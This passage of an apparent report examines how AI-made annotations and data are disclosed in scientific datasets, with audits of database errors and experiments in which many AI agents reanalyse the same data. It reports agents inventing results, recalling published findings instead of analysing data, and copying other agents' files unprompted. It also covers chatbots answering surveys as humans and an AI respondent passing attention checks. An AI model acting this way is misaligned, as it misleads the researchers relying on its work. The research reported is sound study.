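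A written disclosure can give more detail than a yes-or-no field, but it is much harder to search. A researcher who wants to exclude Zenodo datasets with machine-made annotations might search the descriptions for "ChatGPT". That search will return datasets about ChatGPT and datasets whose authors state that they did not use it. It will miss descriptions that mention only "a large language model" or a different product. A field with fixed values would let the researcher exclude the annotated datasets with one line of code.

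Zenodo can't take such a field from DataCite, through which it registers identifiers for its datasets. DataCite (2026) released version 4.7 of its metadata schema on 3 March 2026. None of the 20 main properties in DataCite's documentation is for AI use. A creator can be listed as "Personal" or "Organizational", with no option for software. The most natural place for a disclosure is the free-text description.

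Version 4.7 does make it easier to link a dataset to the code behind it. It accepts SWHIDs, identifiers from the Software Heritage archive that point to an exact version of source code, and it lets depositors explain an unusual link in words. This would suit the fixed scripts in the kidney pipeline but wouldn't help much with a commercial language model, whose code and weights aren't in a public archive.

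DataCite describes its schema as generic and not meant to replace each discipline's detailed metadata, which suggests that a field for machine-made annotations belongs in standards like Camtrap DP. A field in the generic schema would also help, because people in every discipline now use AI and a general search service may read only the generic metadata. A single property with the values "yes", "no" and "unknown" would let users exclude or inspect whole datasets, though not single annotations.

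Croissant, a metadata format for machine learning datasets, has no core property for flagging AI-made content either, and it accepts only a person or an organisation as a creator (MLCommons, *Croissant Format Specification*, 2026). But version 1.1, published in January 2026, comes closer because it uses PROV for provenance. MLCommons (2026) presents this as a way to record the history of a dataset, a file or an individual record. A Croissant file could therefore state that an AI agent chose the name of cluster 17. A program could find all such records only if depositors wrote their PROV statements consistently.

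Croissant also has a "responsible AI" (RAI) extension, with fields for how people collected, processed and annotated the data. MLCommons defines many of these fields, including the annotation protocol, as plain text, so a program can check whether they are empty but can't easily interpret their contents.

Bridge2AI, a US programme that prepares biomedical data for use with AI, has a more structured label. Its schema lets depositors list automated annotation tools, give each tool's known accuracy, and attach this information to part of a dataset. The kidney laboratory could define its eight unchecked names as a subset and give the agent's accuracy on similar tissue.

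### Stricter rules at a conference and a publisher

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has a track for papers that present datasets. For the 2026 conference, it required authors in this track to supply Croissant metadata with a minimum set of responsible AI (RAI) fields (NeurIPS, 2026). Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) warned in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that missing RAI fields would be flagged during review. Zenodo has no comparable consequence for depositors who leave such information out.

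The online form for these fields, NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, has a switch for synthetic content. Authors should set it to "yes" if any part of the dataset is synthetic, and are encouraged to name the generator and describe how they checked its output. A separate part covers each activity, such as collection, filtering or annotation, and the human or synthetic agents that carried it out.

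The kidney laboratory might reasonably leave the switch at "no", because its cells are real, and list the AI agent under annotation. Someone who filtered datasets only by the switch would then miss the machine-made names. The form is more helpful for names that a person approved. If a language model labels the data first and people review the labels, authors should describe how the two worked together, because the quality of the result depends on both. ECO and Camtrap DP have no place for that description.

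In *Generative AI policies for journals*, Elsevier, which publishes *Data in Brief* among other journals, asks authors to declare AI help with preparing a manuscript in a separate statement and to describe any AI used in the research itself in the Methods section. A paper with no AI declaration may therefore still contain machine-made annotations, and a reader who wants to know about the data has to look in the Methods.

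| Standard or venue | What software can filter by | Smallest unit | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camtrap DP | Human or machine, and the name of either | One observation | No |
| Darwin Core | Nothing specific to machine identification | None | No |
| DICOM segmentation | Automatic, semiautomatic or manual | One outlined segment | Yes |
| DICOM Synthetic Data | Yes or no | One image or other object | No |
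| Zenodo | Nothing; disclosure is in the description | Whatever the depositor describes | Expected, without removal for silence |
| DataCite 4.7 | Nothing specific to AI | None | No |
| Croissant 1.1 | PROV statements, if present | One record | No |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Synthetic content, and types of agent | One dataset or activity | Yes |

### The EU's duty to mark synthetic content

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-detectable form. This requirement reaches scientific datasets only indirectly. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026, and the European Commission later proposed extra time for systems already on the market.

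The system's provider would have to mark the text the model returned, so the kidney laboratory wouldn't break the marking duty by depositing an unlabelled table. But a three-word cell name has little room for a hidden watermark, and a mark in the reply's metadata would disappear when a script extracted the name. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, along with their output.

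People who use AI systems must also disclose deepfakes and, in some cases, text that informs the public about matters of public interest. An invented microscope image that passed for a real one might count as a deepfake, but a column of cell types almost certainly wouldn't, so for most annotations the rules of repositories and publishers matter more than the Act.

### How often people fill in the fields

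The ODI, a British organisation that promotes open data, reports that more than 800,000 datasets on the hosting platform Hugging Face have Croissant metadata. But according to hosting guidelines from NeurIPS, Hugging Face and similar platforms automatically fill in only the core fields, and authors have to add the RAI fields themselves. The ODI's figure is therefore very little evidence of what people disclose.

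An earlier edition of the NeurIPS track better shows what happens when authors have to make the effort. The organisers found that most accepted papers included the required Croissant metadata, though 11.9% of datasets had no licence information at first and 4.9% had no description. They reported that use of the RAI extension "remained minimal" but gave no percentage.

This is evidence about documentation in general, not AI use in particular. The extension also covers bias, sensitive content and collection methods, so an author who ignored it may have had no AI use to declare. Still, these authors were machine learning researchers submitting datasets for peer review, and they presumably understood the format better than most depositors. Biologists and historians probably fill in similar optional fields no more often.

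The 2026 requirement should raise the completion rate, but a completed field can still be wrong. The form's instruction to "switch to 'yes'" for synthetic content suggests that the field starts at "no". If so, an author could complete it without considering the question. Leaving the field blank by default would prevent this, because the author would have to choose.

None of these figures is a disclosure rate, which would require knowing how many depositors used AI as well as how many declared it. Surveys can estimate use, but the one by Codreanu and colleagues covered AI use of every kind. Comparing its result with the number of declarations on datasets would exaggerate the gap between use and disclosure, because many of the scientists surveyed may never have used AI on data they shared.

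Studies of writing can use software that looks for statistical signs of AI in text, although it makes mistakes and tends to miss text that a person has revised. The software can't do this for a column of data, because "regulatory T cells" is the same phrase whether a person or a model wrote it. Also, because Elsevier separates AI declarations from the Methods, an audit that counted only the declarations would measure disclosure of AI help with manuscripts and miss any annotation method properly described in the Methods.

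A better audit could start from projects with independent evidence of AI use, such as a coding agent's co-author lines in the Git history. An auditor could sample these projects, find the datasets they deposited and check whether the descriptions mention AI. The result would apply only to projects that kept such a history. Their authors are probably more open than average, so the audit would probably overestimate how often depositors disclose AI use.

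## How machine output has contaminated scientific datasets

Nobody has measured how often depositors label their AI use, but there is better evidence on how often machine-made data are wrong. Biologists have audited protein databases for about two decades, and social scientists have begun to look for language models among their survey respondents. Both have found contamination, meaning that a dataset contains wrong or machine-made material that users take for something else. The usual problem in protein databases is a wrong statement that looks right. A chatbot's answer to a survey may be sensible and still be contamination, because the researcher counts it as a person's opinion.

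### How copying spreads an error

Most proteins in public databases have functions assigned by software, which compares a new protein's sequence with those already in a database and copies the function listed for a close match. The copied function can be wrong because the match was mislabeled or because the two proteins do different jobs despite their similar sequences. Software can later copy the function, along with any error, from the new record to other proteins.

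A spelling mistake shows how errors can spread between protein entries. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports 99 entries with the description "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". Of these, 62 fall into eight families of similar sequences, which suggests that software copied the typo between related entries. A wrong function can spread in the same way but is much harder to notice, because its description looks normal.

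Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, applied probability theory to these chains of copying. They extended a model from 2002, which covered a simple database, to databases arranged in levels. A much simpler calculation is enough to show why the length of a chain matters. Suppose that 2% of the original records are wrong, and that each round of copying introduces an error into 5% of the records that would otherwise have been right. After *n* rounds, the share of correct records is:

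```
0.98 × 0.95^n
```

| Rounds of copying | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 79.8% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 24.2% |

Most of the errors come from copying. Halving the error rate in the original records, to 1%, would lower the final error rate only from 24.2% to 23.4%, while halving the error rate in each round of copying would lower it to 13.7%.

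The calculation assumes that every record is five copies from an original, that each copy carries the same 5% risk of error, and that a wrong record never becomes right by chance. In a real database, some functions come straight from an experiment and others from chains of copies of unknown length.

It also assumes that nobody corrects any records, which is its most important assumption. If curators fixed half of the wrong records after each round, the share of wrong records would level off just below 5%. That correction rate is probably too optimistic. *Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes* followed up 186 bacterial proteins whose automated annotations were often inaccurate. Relevant data for most of them had been public for over five years, but by December 2023 neither Swiss-Prot nor the other curated databases that the paper checked had used those data to update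 any of the proteins' annotations.

A label such as "electronic annotation" shows that a computer made the last copy but not how many copies came before, so a reader can't use it to tell a 7% risk from a 24% risk. A record that linked each annotation to its source would let software count the copies.

### Wrong functions in enzyme databases

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured how far such errors had spread. It checked 7,255 sequences from Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL, GenBank NR (a large sequence archive) and KEGG (a database of metabolic pathways). Each sequence's annotation placed it in one of 37 enzyme families that researchers had already studied closely in the laboratory. These families belong to six superfamilies, larger groups of related enzymes that may catalyse different reactions.

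Schnoes and colleagues counted a sequence as misannotated if it failed any of four tests. The sequence had to match the patterns of its superfamily and then those of its particular family, contain the amino acids that the reaction depends on, and score above a threshold on a statistical model of the family.

Swiss-Prot, where curators review the entries, had an error rate close to 0% for most families. In the other three databases, the average error rate for a superfamily ranged from 5% to 63%. For ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the sequences were misannotated in at least one database. About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were overpredictions, in which the annotation was more specific than the evidence allowed. For example, an annotation might name the reaction a protein catalysed when the evidence supported only its superfamily.

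The errors had also become more common. Almost none of the relevant sequences deposited in GenBank NR in 1993 were misannotated, compared with about 40% of those from 2005. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked a random sample of 111 misannotated entries, 96% still had the same annotation and three had been corrected.

The method seems sound, since the audit had correctly classified 26 of the 27 proteins for which laboratory results later became available. But the 40% figure isn't an error rate for proteins in general, because the audit covered superfamilies whose members catalyse different reactions, where copying an annotation from a relative is most likely to go wrong.

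Anyone who had used only Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt labeled "reviewed", would have avoided nearly all of these errors but would have had far fewer proteins to work with. A few protein families had high error rates even in Swiss-Prot. One of its entries listed a soybean protein as glyoxalase I, although a published experiment had shown it to be a different enzyme.

Schnoes and colleagues judged the sequences by computer. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, made the proteins and tested them. They chose one class of enzymes, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases, from BRENDA, an enzyme database that imports its predicted functions from UniProt. The experiment went as follows:

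1. They downloaded 1,058 sequences from the 2017 version of BRENDA. Only 17 of these had experimental evidence or a curator's annotation based on it.
2. They picked 122 sequences from across the class and had bacteria produce the proteins.
3. Of these proteins, 65 dissolved, which they had to do before anyone could test them.
4. They mixed each of the 65 with six substances that enzymes in this class might act on.

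All the known enzymes in the class share a domain, a section of the protein with its own structure. Of the 24 tested proteins with this domain, 14 showed the predicted activity. The other 41 tested proteins lacked the domain. Six of those acted on a single substance, which is unusual for this class, and the remaining 35 were inactive or showed no consistent pattern. Further tests found that some of the 41 belonged to four other classes of enzyme.

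Proteins without the domain made up 78% of the class, so Rembeza and Engqvist inferred that at least 78% of its annotations were wrong. They extrapolated from the 41 tested proteins, and some of the inactive ones may have folded badly in the test. But the missing domain is separate evidence that the annotations were wrong.

By 2019 the figure had risen to 87%. The class had grown considerably, but the number of sequences with the right domain had fallen by 11, so all the growth came from sequences that probably didn't belong there. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* later ran a newer prediction tool on the same data, and the tool did not assign the expected function to 86% of the 2017 sequences and 90% of the 2019 sequences. Because this tool also makes predictions, its agreement adds only modest support.

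The original mistake may have been human. When researchers discovered one of the other enzymes, L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenase, they mistook it for an oxidase, and it went into this class. Rembeza and Engqvist suggest, while calling it speculation, that the error then spread to similar proteins. In that case, labeling every copy "automatic" would be accurate but would lead readers to suspect the software. Tracing the error back to the mistaken paper would require a record of the whole chain of copying.

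Rembeza and Engqvist also found that, across BRENDA, nearly 18% of sequences shared less than a quarter of their amino acids with the closest well-studied enzyme in their class, which is too little to assign them that enzyme's function with confidence. They did not test these proteins, and some may have their annotated functions.

### Human DNA that became bacterial proteins

Software can also annotate a protein that doesn't exist. In 2019, Breitwieser, Pertea and colleagues, in *Human contamination in bacterial genomes has created thousands of spurious proteins*, searched about 130,000 bacterial and archaeal genomes in RefSeq for human DNA. They found it in 2,250 of them, almost all unfinished drafts. It had turned into bacterial proteins through a series of ordinary steps:

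1. Traces of human DNA, which is nearly always present in a laboratory, got into a bacterial sample.
2. Software compared the sequences with the human reference genome in order to remove human ones. But the reference lacked many copies of repetitive human DNA, so some of these repeats got through.
3. The repeats ended up as short, separate pieces of the supposed bacterial genome. Half of the pieces were no longer than 356 DNA letters.
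4. Gene-finding software came across a stretch that could in principle code for a protein, and recorded a bacterial protein.
5. The protein entered public databases, where other software used it as evidence when annotating other genomes.

The last step made the error look more credible. According to the review *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, annotation software typically looks for known relatives of a protein first and predicts genes from scratch only if that fails. Once one false protein was in the database, the software would find a match for the same human repeat in another contaminated genome. One false protein appeared in 59 genome assemblies. A biologist who saw the same protein in many distantly related bacteria could reasonably conclude that evolution had preserved it because it was important.

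Breitwieser and colleagues traced 3,437 entries in GenBank NR and TrEMBL to human repeats. That is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of entries in those databases, but the share of newly assembled genomes with contamination had risen from 0.7% in 2015 to 2.8% in 2018. The TrEMBL entries had the usual "unreviewed" label, which was correct but did not distinguish them from the millions of genuine proteins in the same database.

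Later searches found much more contamination of other kinds. *Terminating contamination* reports over two million contaminated entries in GenBank. In RefSeq, the contaminated stretches of DNA coded for 47,943 proteins. Many may well be real proteins from another species, such as bacterial proteins in the turkey genome. *ContScout* found more than 50,000 contaminating proteins in 844 published genomes of animals, plants, fungi and other eukaryotes. An older tool, Conterminator, found between 327 and 14,148 in the same genomes, depending on its reference database, so any single count of contamination depends as much on the detector as on the data.

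Gene-finding software can also merge separate genes into one. *Chimeric mis-annotations of genes remain pervasive in eukaryotic non-model organisms* describes records with this error. Its searches date from November 2024, so the problem is not limited to older databases.

### Evidence in favour of electronic annotations

Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, came to a more favourable view of computer-made annotations than these audits might suggest. They checked what had happened by January 2011 to the electronic Gene Ontology (GO) annotations from January 2008, which carry the code IEA.

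An annotation counted as confirmed if a new experiment supported it, and as rejected if an experiment contradicted it or the database had removed it. Reliability was the number confirmed divided by the number confirmed or rejected. Electronic annotations scored 0.52 on average, while annotations curators made from non-experimental evidence, such as similar sequences or review articles, scored 0.33.

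Part of the gap arose because the database had withdrawn a large batch of mouse annotations over doubts about the papers behind them. These annotations all had the same evidence code, and excluding that code raises the curators' score to 0.58. Electronic annotations therefore appear to have done about as well as those curators made without an experiment to rely on. The comparison doesn't cover annotations based directly on experiments, because those were the standard used to judge the others.

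Reliability is the share of electronic annotations confirmed by experiments, out of those either confirmed or removed. Suppose a database holds 1,000 electronic annotations. Over three years, experiments confirm 52, the database removes 48, and nothing happens to the other 900. The reliability is 52 out of 100, or 0.52, but this does not mean that 48% of all the annotations are wrong, because the quality of the 900 remains unknown. The score can also be too high, because databases rarely record that a protein lacks a function, or too low, because a removal may reflect a stricter policy rather than an error. Škunca and colleagues found a likely case of such policy-driven removals in HAMAP2GO, an annotation source whose maintainers had just adopted more cautious rules.

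The estimated error rate also depends on how it is measured. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, added errors to the data at known rates and measured how much this reduced agreement between the annotations of similar sequences. They used that relationship to estimate that 28% to 30% of curators' annotations were already wrong, including 49% of those based on similar sequences.

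In a later audit, *Detecting Gene Ontology misannotations using taxon-specific rate ratio comparisons*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues report that Jones and colleagues counted terms as errors even if they were merely too general or too specific. Škunca and colleagues were more lenient and didn't count an annotation as rejected if a curator replaced "enzyme" with a particular kind of enzyme, because the old annotation was still true.

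Wei and colleagues looked for protein annotations that appear in the wrong part of the tree of life. About 35% of the fungal proteins in their data had the annotation "nucleus", but only 6 of 19,922 bacterial proteins did. Those six were suspicious because bacteria have no nucleus. Since a rare annotation can be correct, the team checked every flagged term by hand, and they confirmed 250 probable errors among 20 well-studied species in a November 2018 release.

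Of these errors, 56% had the code IBA, which means an expert had reviewed the evolutionary tree behind the annotation. Only 37% were electronic, although electronic annotations were by far the largest group in the data. In one case, a DNA repair protein from the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* had the annotations "nucleus" and "mitochondrion". Its family tree included plants, animals and fungi, and some of the plant proteins were among the bacterial ones. The common ancestor of all the proteins with known locations was therefore the root of the tree, so every descendant inherited the annotations, including the bacterial proteins.

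A user who had deleted all the electronic annotations and kept the reviewed ones would have kept most of these errors. This doesn't show that expert review makes annotations worse, because trees that span all of life are unusually likely to produce the type of error that Wei and colleagues searched for, and their method would miss a bacterial protein with the wrong bacterial function.

| Audit | What counted as an error | Result |
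|---|---|---|
| Schnoes and colleagues | Failing any of four tests of family membership | 5–63% by superfamily, outside Swiss-Prot |
| Rembeza and Engqvist | Lacking the usual domain, with laboratory tests of a sample | At least 78% of one enzyme class |
| Jones and colleagues | Any mismatch, including terms that were too general | 28–30% of curators' GO annotations |
| Škunca and colleagues | Later removal or contradiction | Reliability of 0.52 for electronic annotations |
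| Wei and colleagues | A function in the wrong part of the tree of life | 250 cases, with no overall rate |

These figures cover different proteins and years and use different definitions, so they can't be averaged, and no single one is the error rate of machine annotation.

Škunca and colleagues also explain why a label can fail. They compared six sources of electronic annotation, all labelled with the code IEA, and found large differences in quality. Annotations derived from enzyme numbers and from standard terms for a protein's location in the cell did best. Each annotation's source was recorded in a separate column, but many users and tools ignored it. Using a single code for all electronic annotations therefore encouraged people to distrust the good sources along with the bad.

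### Recent databases and newer models

Copying between databases is still a problem in 2026. *Ruby* (2026) describes an AI model that predicts the potency of possible drugs. To prepare its training data, the developers compared records in two public databases, ChEMBL and BindingDB, with the original documents. Of about 2.5 million records in the audit's scope, they removed 486,600 and marked another 52,575 for correction.

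Many of the removed records may have been right. The developers discarded 338,718 of them by dropping whole groups of tests when at least 20% of the compounds sampled from a group had errors. That makes sense for training a model, but it means the number of removals is not a count of errors.

One of the errors confused two proteins with similar names. A patent reported how strongly 885 compounds act on FLAP (5-lipoxygenase-activating protein), but BindingDB listed the target as flap endonuclease 1, and ChEMBL imported the mistake. A person or a simple text-matching program could have made it, which is a good reason to record how each name was matched.

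Machine learning may reduce some of the older errors, but it introduces new ones. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* examined predictions for more than 450 proteins of unknown function in the bacterium *E. coli*. The models mostly failed to find new functions, and they made basic errors of logic that human annotators avoid by using existing knowledge.

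Generative models can now write annotations at a much larger scale. *Generative reasoning emulating expert curation moves protein functional annotation beyond pattern matching* (2026) presents SeqStudio, which its developers have used to write millions of protein annotations. Most of these proteins have no expert-checked annotations, so the developers propose using SeqStudio to check whether annotations are correct as well. They tested it on 3,600 answers from 12 other language models. In one example, it rejected a wrong enzyme name, as experts did.

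That is encouraging for checking other models' work, but SeqStudio may repeat its mistakes when it checks its own. In the calculation about copying, an error that passes such a check counts the same as an unchecked one.

### Language models in data that should come from people

Researchers often pay people on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to complete short tasks or answer questions. Much of this data is useful only because a person produced it. A language model can finish many of the tasks in seconds, and workers who use one still get paid.

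In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to shorten the abstracts of medical papers, and tested how many used a language model to do it. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's, and recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted in text. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model.

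The study was small, and summarising suits language models particularly well, so the estimate shouldn't be applied to crowd work in general. In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues put the figure at around 30% when they gave workers no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut that by about half. The summaries written with AI were high-quality but resembled one another, which is a problem for studying how people differ.

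Survey data can also contain machine output. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero report that 34% of the participants they surveyed on the research platform Prolific said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. The figure is self-reported, so the true share could be higher. It also includes people who used AI to polish their own opinions, whose answers may still be useful.

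A program can also take a survey without a person involved. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the simple questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how many real surveys contain such respondents, but a dataset in which everyone passed the checks could still contain them.

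None of the answers in these cases were labeled for AI use. They were implicitly labeled as human, since people assume that survey responses come from people. A box for participants to tick if they used AI would catch those who see nothing wrong with using it, but not anyone running a program to collect payments, because ticking the box would cost them money. Keystroke records are harder to fake than a tick, although a program that controls a browser can presumably imitate typing too.

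### Invented authors on Zenodo

Some machine-made records are fraudulent. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes a large group of them on Zenodo. Although these are papers rather than datasets, their titles, authors and dates enter DataCite's metadata, which other services collect and researchers use to study science itself.

The investigation started from language models' tendency to choose the same few names when asked to invent an expert. Brzozowski and Chung gave various models 30 prompts of this kind, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered about two-thirds of them with "Elena Vasquez", often paired with "Marcus Chen". Later versions of Claude did this much less.

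Brzozowski and Chung found both names in academic records, some of which cited two journals that don't appear to exist. They then searched Zenodo for the titles of those journals and found 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 had three things in common:

- **The journal.** Crossref, the main registry for journal articles, had no entry for either title.
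- **The date.** The records gave publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but DataCite's own timestamps showed that 99% of them were registered in March and April 2026.
- **The links.** None pointed to a publisher's version of the paper, as a genuine copy normally would.

There were one or two registrations a month until the end of 2025, and 991 in March 2026. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, although nobody had searched for that name.

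The evidence of backdating is very strong, because depositors enter the publication date themselves but can't change DataCite's timestamp. The evidence that a language model wrote the papers is more circumstantial. It rests on the speed of the uploads and on the authors' names, and Elena Vasquez was the only frequent name that the tested models also favoured. Still, a language model is a much more plausible explanation than a person writing about 25 papers a day for two months.

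The total could be far higher than 1,655, since the search covered only two journal titles. The harm so far seems limited. As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of these records, and Brzozowski and Chung found no sign that genuine papers had cited them.

Maiberg (2026) reported on the work for the news site 404 Media in August, in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*. Brzozowski told him that the names may soon become less useful for identifying a particular model, because text containing them is spreading online and into other models' training data. Innocent people also have these names, so a name alone should never be grounds for removing a paper.

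Brzozowski and Chung mention no written disclosure of AI use on the records. A dedicated field for it would probably have made no difference, because someone who invents a journal and a date is unlikely to be honest about using AI. Information that the depositor didn't control exposed the records.

### What labels might have prevented

The audits and cases show that machine output contaminates scientific data, but they rarely measure what a label would have prevented. Measuring that would require knowing who used the wrong records, what they concluded, and whether a label would have changed those conclusions.

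The difference between Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL comes closest. But Swiss-Prot's entries are better because curators worked on them, and the "reviewed" label only lets users find those entries. Curators may also choose proteins that are better studied and therefore easier to annotate correctly, which would make review look more effective than it is.

Even an accurate label is useful only to readers who understand it. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* argues that non-specialists often don't realize how error-prone automated annotation is. It gives the example of a company that could waste money engineering a microbe around a gene whose listed function is wrong. A better evidence code would not prevent this if the company never looked at the code.

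An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could plant known errors in a protein table, give the table to two groups of biologists, and show the evidence labels to only one group. They would count how many of the errors reached each group's conclusions. A third group could receive labels that also named the source and its measured accuracy, to test whether the extra detail that Škunca and colleagues recommended changes what people do.

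## Experiments that repeat AI-run analyses on the same data

Audits of finished databases can show that a record is wrong, but not whether the same analysis would give a different result if it were run again. Researchers have to repeat the analysis to find that out. They did this with people long before AI agents could do the work, in many-analyst studies, where independent teams get the same data and question and an organiser compares their answers.

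Research teams that analyse the same data often disagree. In one study, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 5% of the time, and nine didn't. In another, 73 teams used identical survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Such studies are rare because they take so much work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) estimate that one finance study with 164 teams took about 27 person-years. An AI agent can finish a similar analysis in about an hour, so experimenters can now repeat an analysis hundreds of times.

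### One prompt, ten runs

Cui and Alexander set a task that a junior analyst might get. The data were 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, in 12 yearly files. A language model had to write Python code that would:

1. Combine the files.
2. Mark an appointment as a reappointment if the same person had already held the same position in the same organisation.
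3. Calculate each organisation's reappointment rate for each year.
4. Estimate whether the rate rises or falls with the number of appointments.
5. Draw a chart.

The experiment covered six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, four temperature settings, and two ways of giving the instructions, all at once or step by step. Ten runs of each combination made 480 attempts. One model, GPT-5-mini, accepts only its default temperature, so all its runs used the same setting.

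Gemini Flash 3 finished every run when it got all the instructions at once, but none when it got them step by step, because its code looked for a file in the wrong place at step 2. In the runs that finished, the estimates fell into distinct clusters, with estimates in different clusters differing in size and even in sign.

Most of the differences arose while the code was preparing the data. Some models left out files or read the years differently. Others sorted tied rows differently, which changed the appointment that counted as the first. About 1.5% of the records lack an organisation, and the runs differed in whether they kept these. In pandas, a popular Python data library, grouping drops such rows by default. A model can therefore drop them without mentioning it, much as the agent in Lie and colleagues' oil simulation never decided whether its fluids were compressible.

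Lowering the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. At zero, a model should always pick the most probable next word and so write the same script every time. One known reason it doesn't is that computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. On a provider's servers, that order can depend on how many other requests are running. When two words are almost equally probable, the change can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. A record that gives the temperature as zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a new run would match.

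Most runs showed no significant relationship, matching a human analyst's result, but a few of the runs given all the instructions at once could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. Cui and Alexander recommend running such an analysis several times, with models from at least two companies, and looking at the whole range of results. They tested only one task, and the models wrote their code without seeing its output. An agent that can inspect and revise its work might behave differently.

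### Changing the model or the request

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used agents that could do this. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, so agents couldn't disagree merely because they had measured different things. They used three datasets, including the one on red cards, and four models. The experimenters also wrote five personas, which are descriptions of the analyst that go into the prompt. One described a neutral analyst, one an analyst who doubted the hypothesis, and one an analyst who believed it. In the other two, the experimenters told the agent to search for supporting evidence, and in the more extreme one they added that they didn't care how it found any.

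Across 4,946 runs, agents given the same data and the same target reached different conclusions. On a question about television news and political views, even analyses that passed an audit found effects ranging from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when agents were given the most extreme persona than when they were given the doubtful one. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

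Another AI model audited the runs by reading their complete transcripts, and rejected about a third of them. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most extreme persona and 23% of those with the neutral one, which narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor needed the transcripts to compare the reported numbers with the code's output, because in pilot runs some agents had written confident reports about invented results, and others had recalled the published red-card findings from their training data instead of analysing the file. The prompt for the most extreme persona also included an instruction not to mention the purpose of the exercise in the report, so a reader would have needed the prompt to discover it. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should publish their exact prompts along with their code and data.

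Gao and Xiao gave all their agents the same instructions and varied the model. They ran 150 copies of the coding agent Claude Code, 100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund between 2015 and 2024. For each hypothesis, it estimated the yearly change in a particular measure.

The agents nearly agreed on some questions. The middle half of their estimates for the gap between buying and selling prices spanned only 0.43 percentage points a year. For trading volume, it spanned 10.69 points, almost entirely because some agents measured volume in dollars and others counted shares. Those that used dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both can be true because share prices rose over the period, but a report that says only that "volume" grew or shrank doesn't show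 which measure was used.

The two models also measured market efficiency differently, with 87% of the Sonnet agents using one family of statistics and all the Opus agents using another. In a separate check with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 measured trading volume in shares, and the spread in the volume results shrank from 10.7 points to 1.7. Running one model many times can therefore make a result look more certain than it is. All 150 Claude agents also fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human teams in the finance study had used a method that none of the agents tried. The wording of the task may have led the agents to fit a trend line.

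### AI peer review and imitation

Each of the 150 agents then received written comments from two AI reviewers and revised its report. The review led 42% of the agents to switch to a different measure, but the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. The agents moved away from the typical answer at least as often as towards it.

In the last stage, every agent read the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80–99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation rather than better analysis, and the figures for trading volume support them. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

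Agreement between agents is weak evidence if they could see one another's work. In trial runs without isolation, agents found other agents' output files and copied them without being told they could. A list of the files each agent could read would let a reviewer judge whether matching answers were independent.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

A reanalysis of the immigration study found that teams with anti-immigration views tended to report that immigration lowers support for welfare, while teams with pro-immigration views tended to report the opposite. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether AI agents would show the same tendency when a prompt gave them a belief.

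They used the immigration question and three others: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, such as a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and one who wants much looser ones. Both personas included an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result. Each run, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, went as follows:

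1. The agent fitted ten statistical models. They varied in such things as the outcome, the countries included and the other factors the model adjusted for. A complete set of these choices is called a specification.
2. It looked at the results, explained what it would change, and fitted ten more. After ten rounds it had tried 100 specifications.
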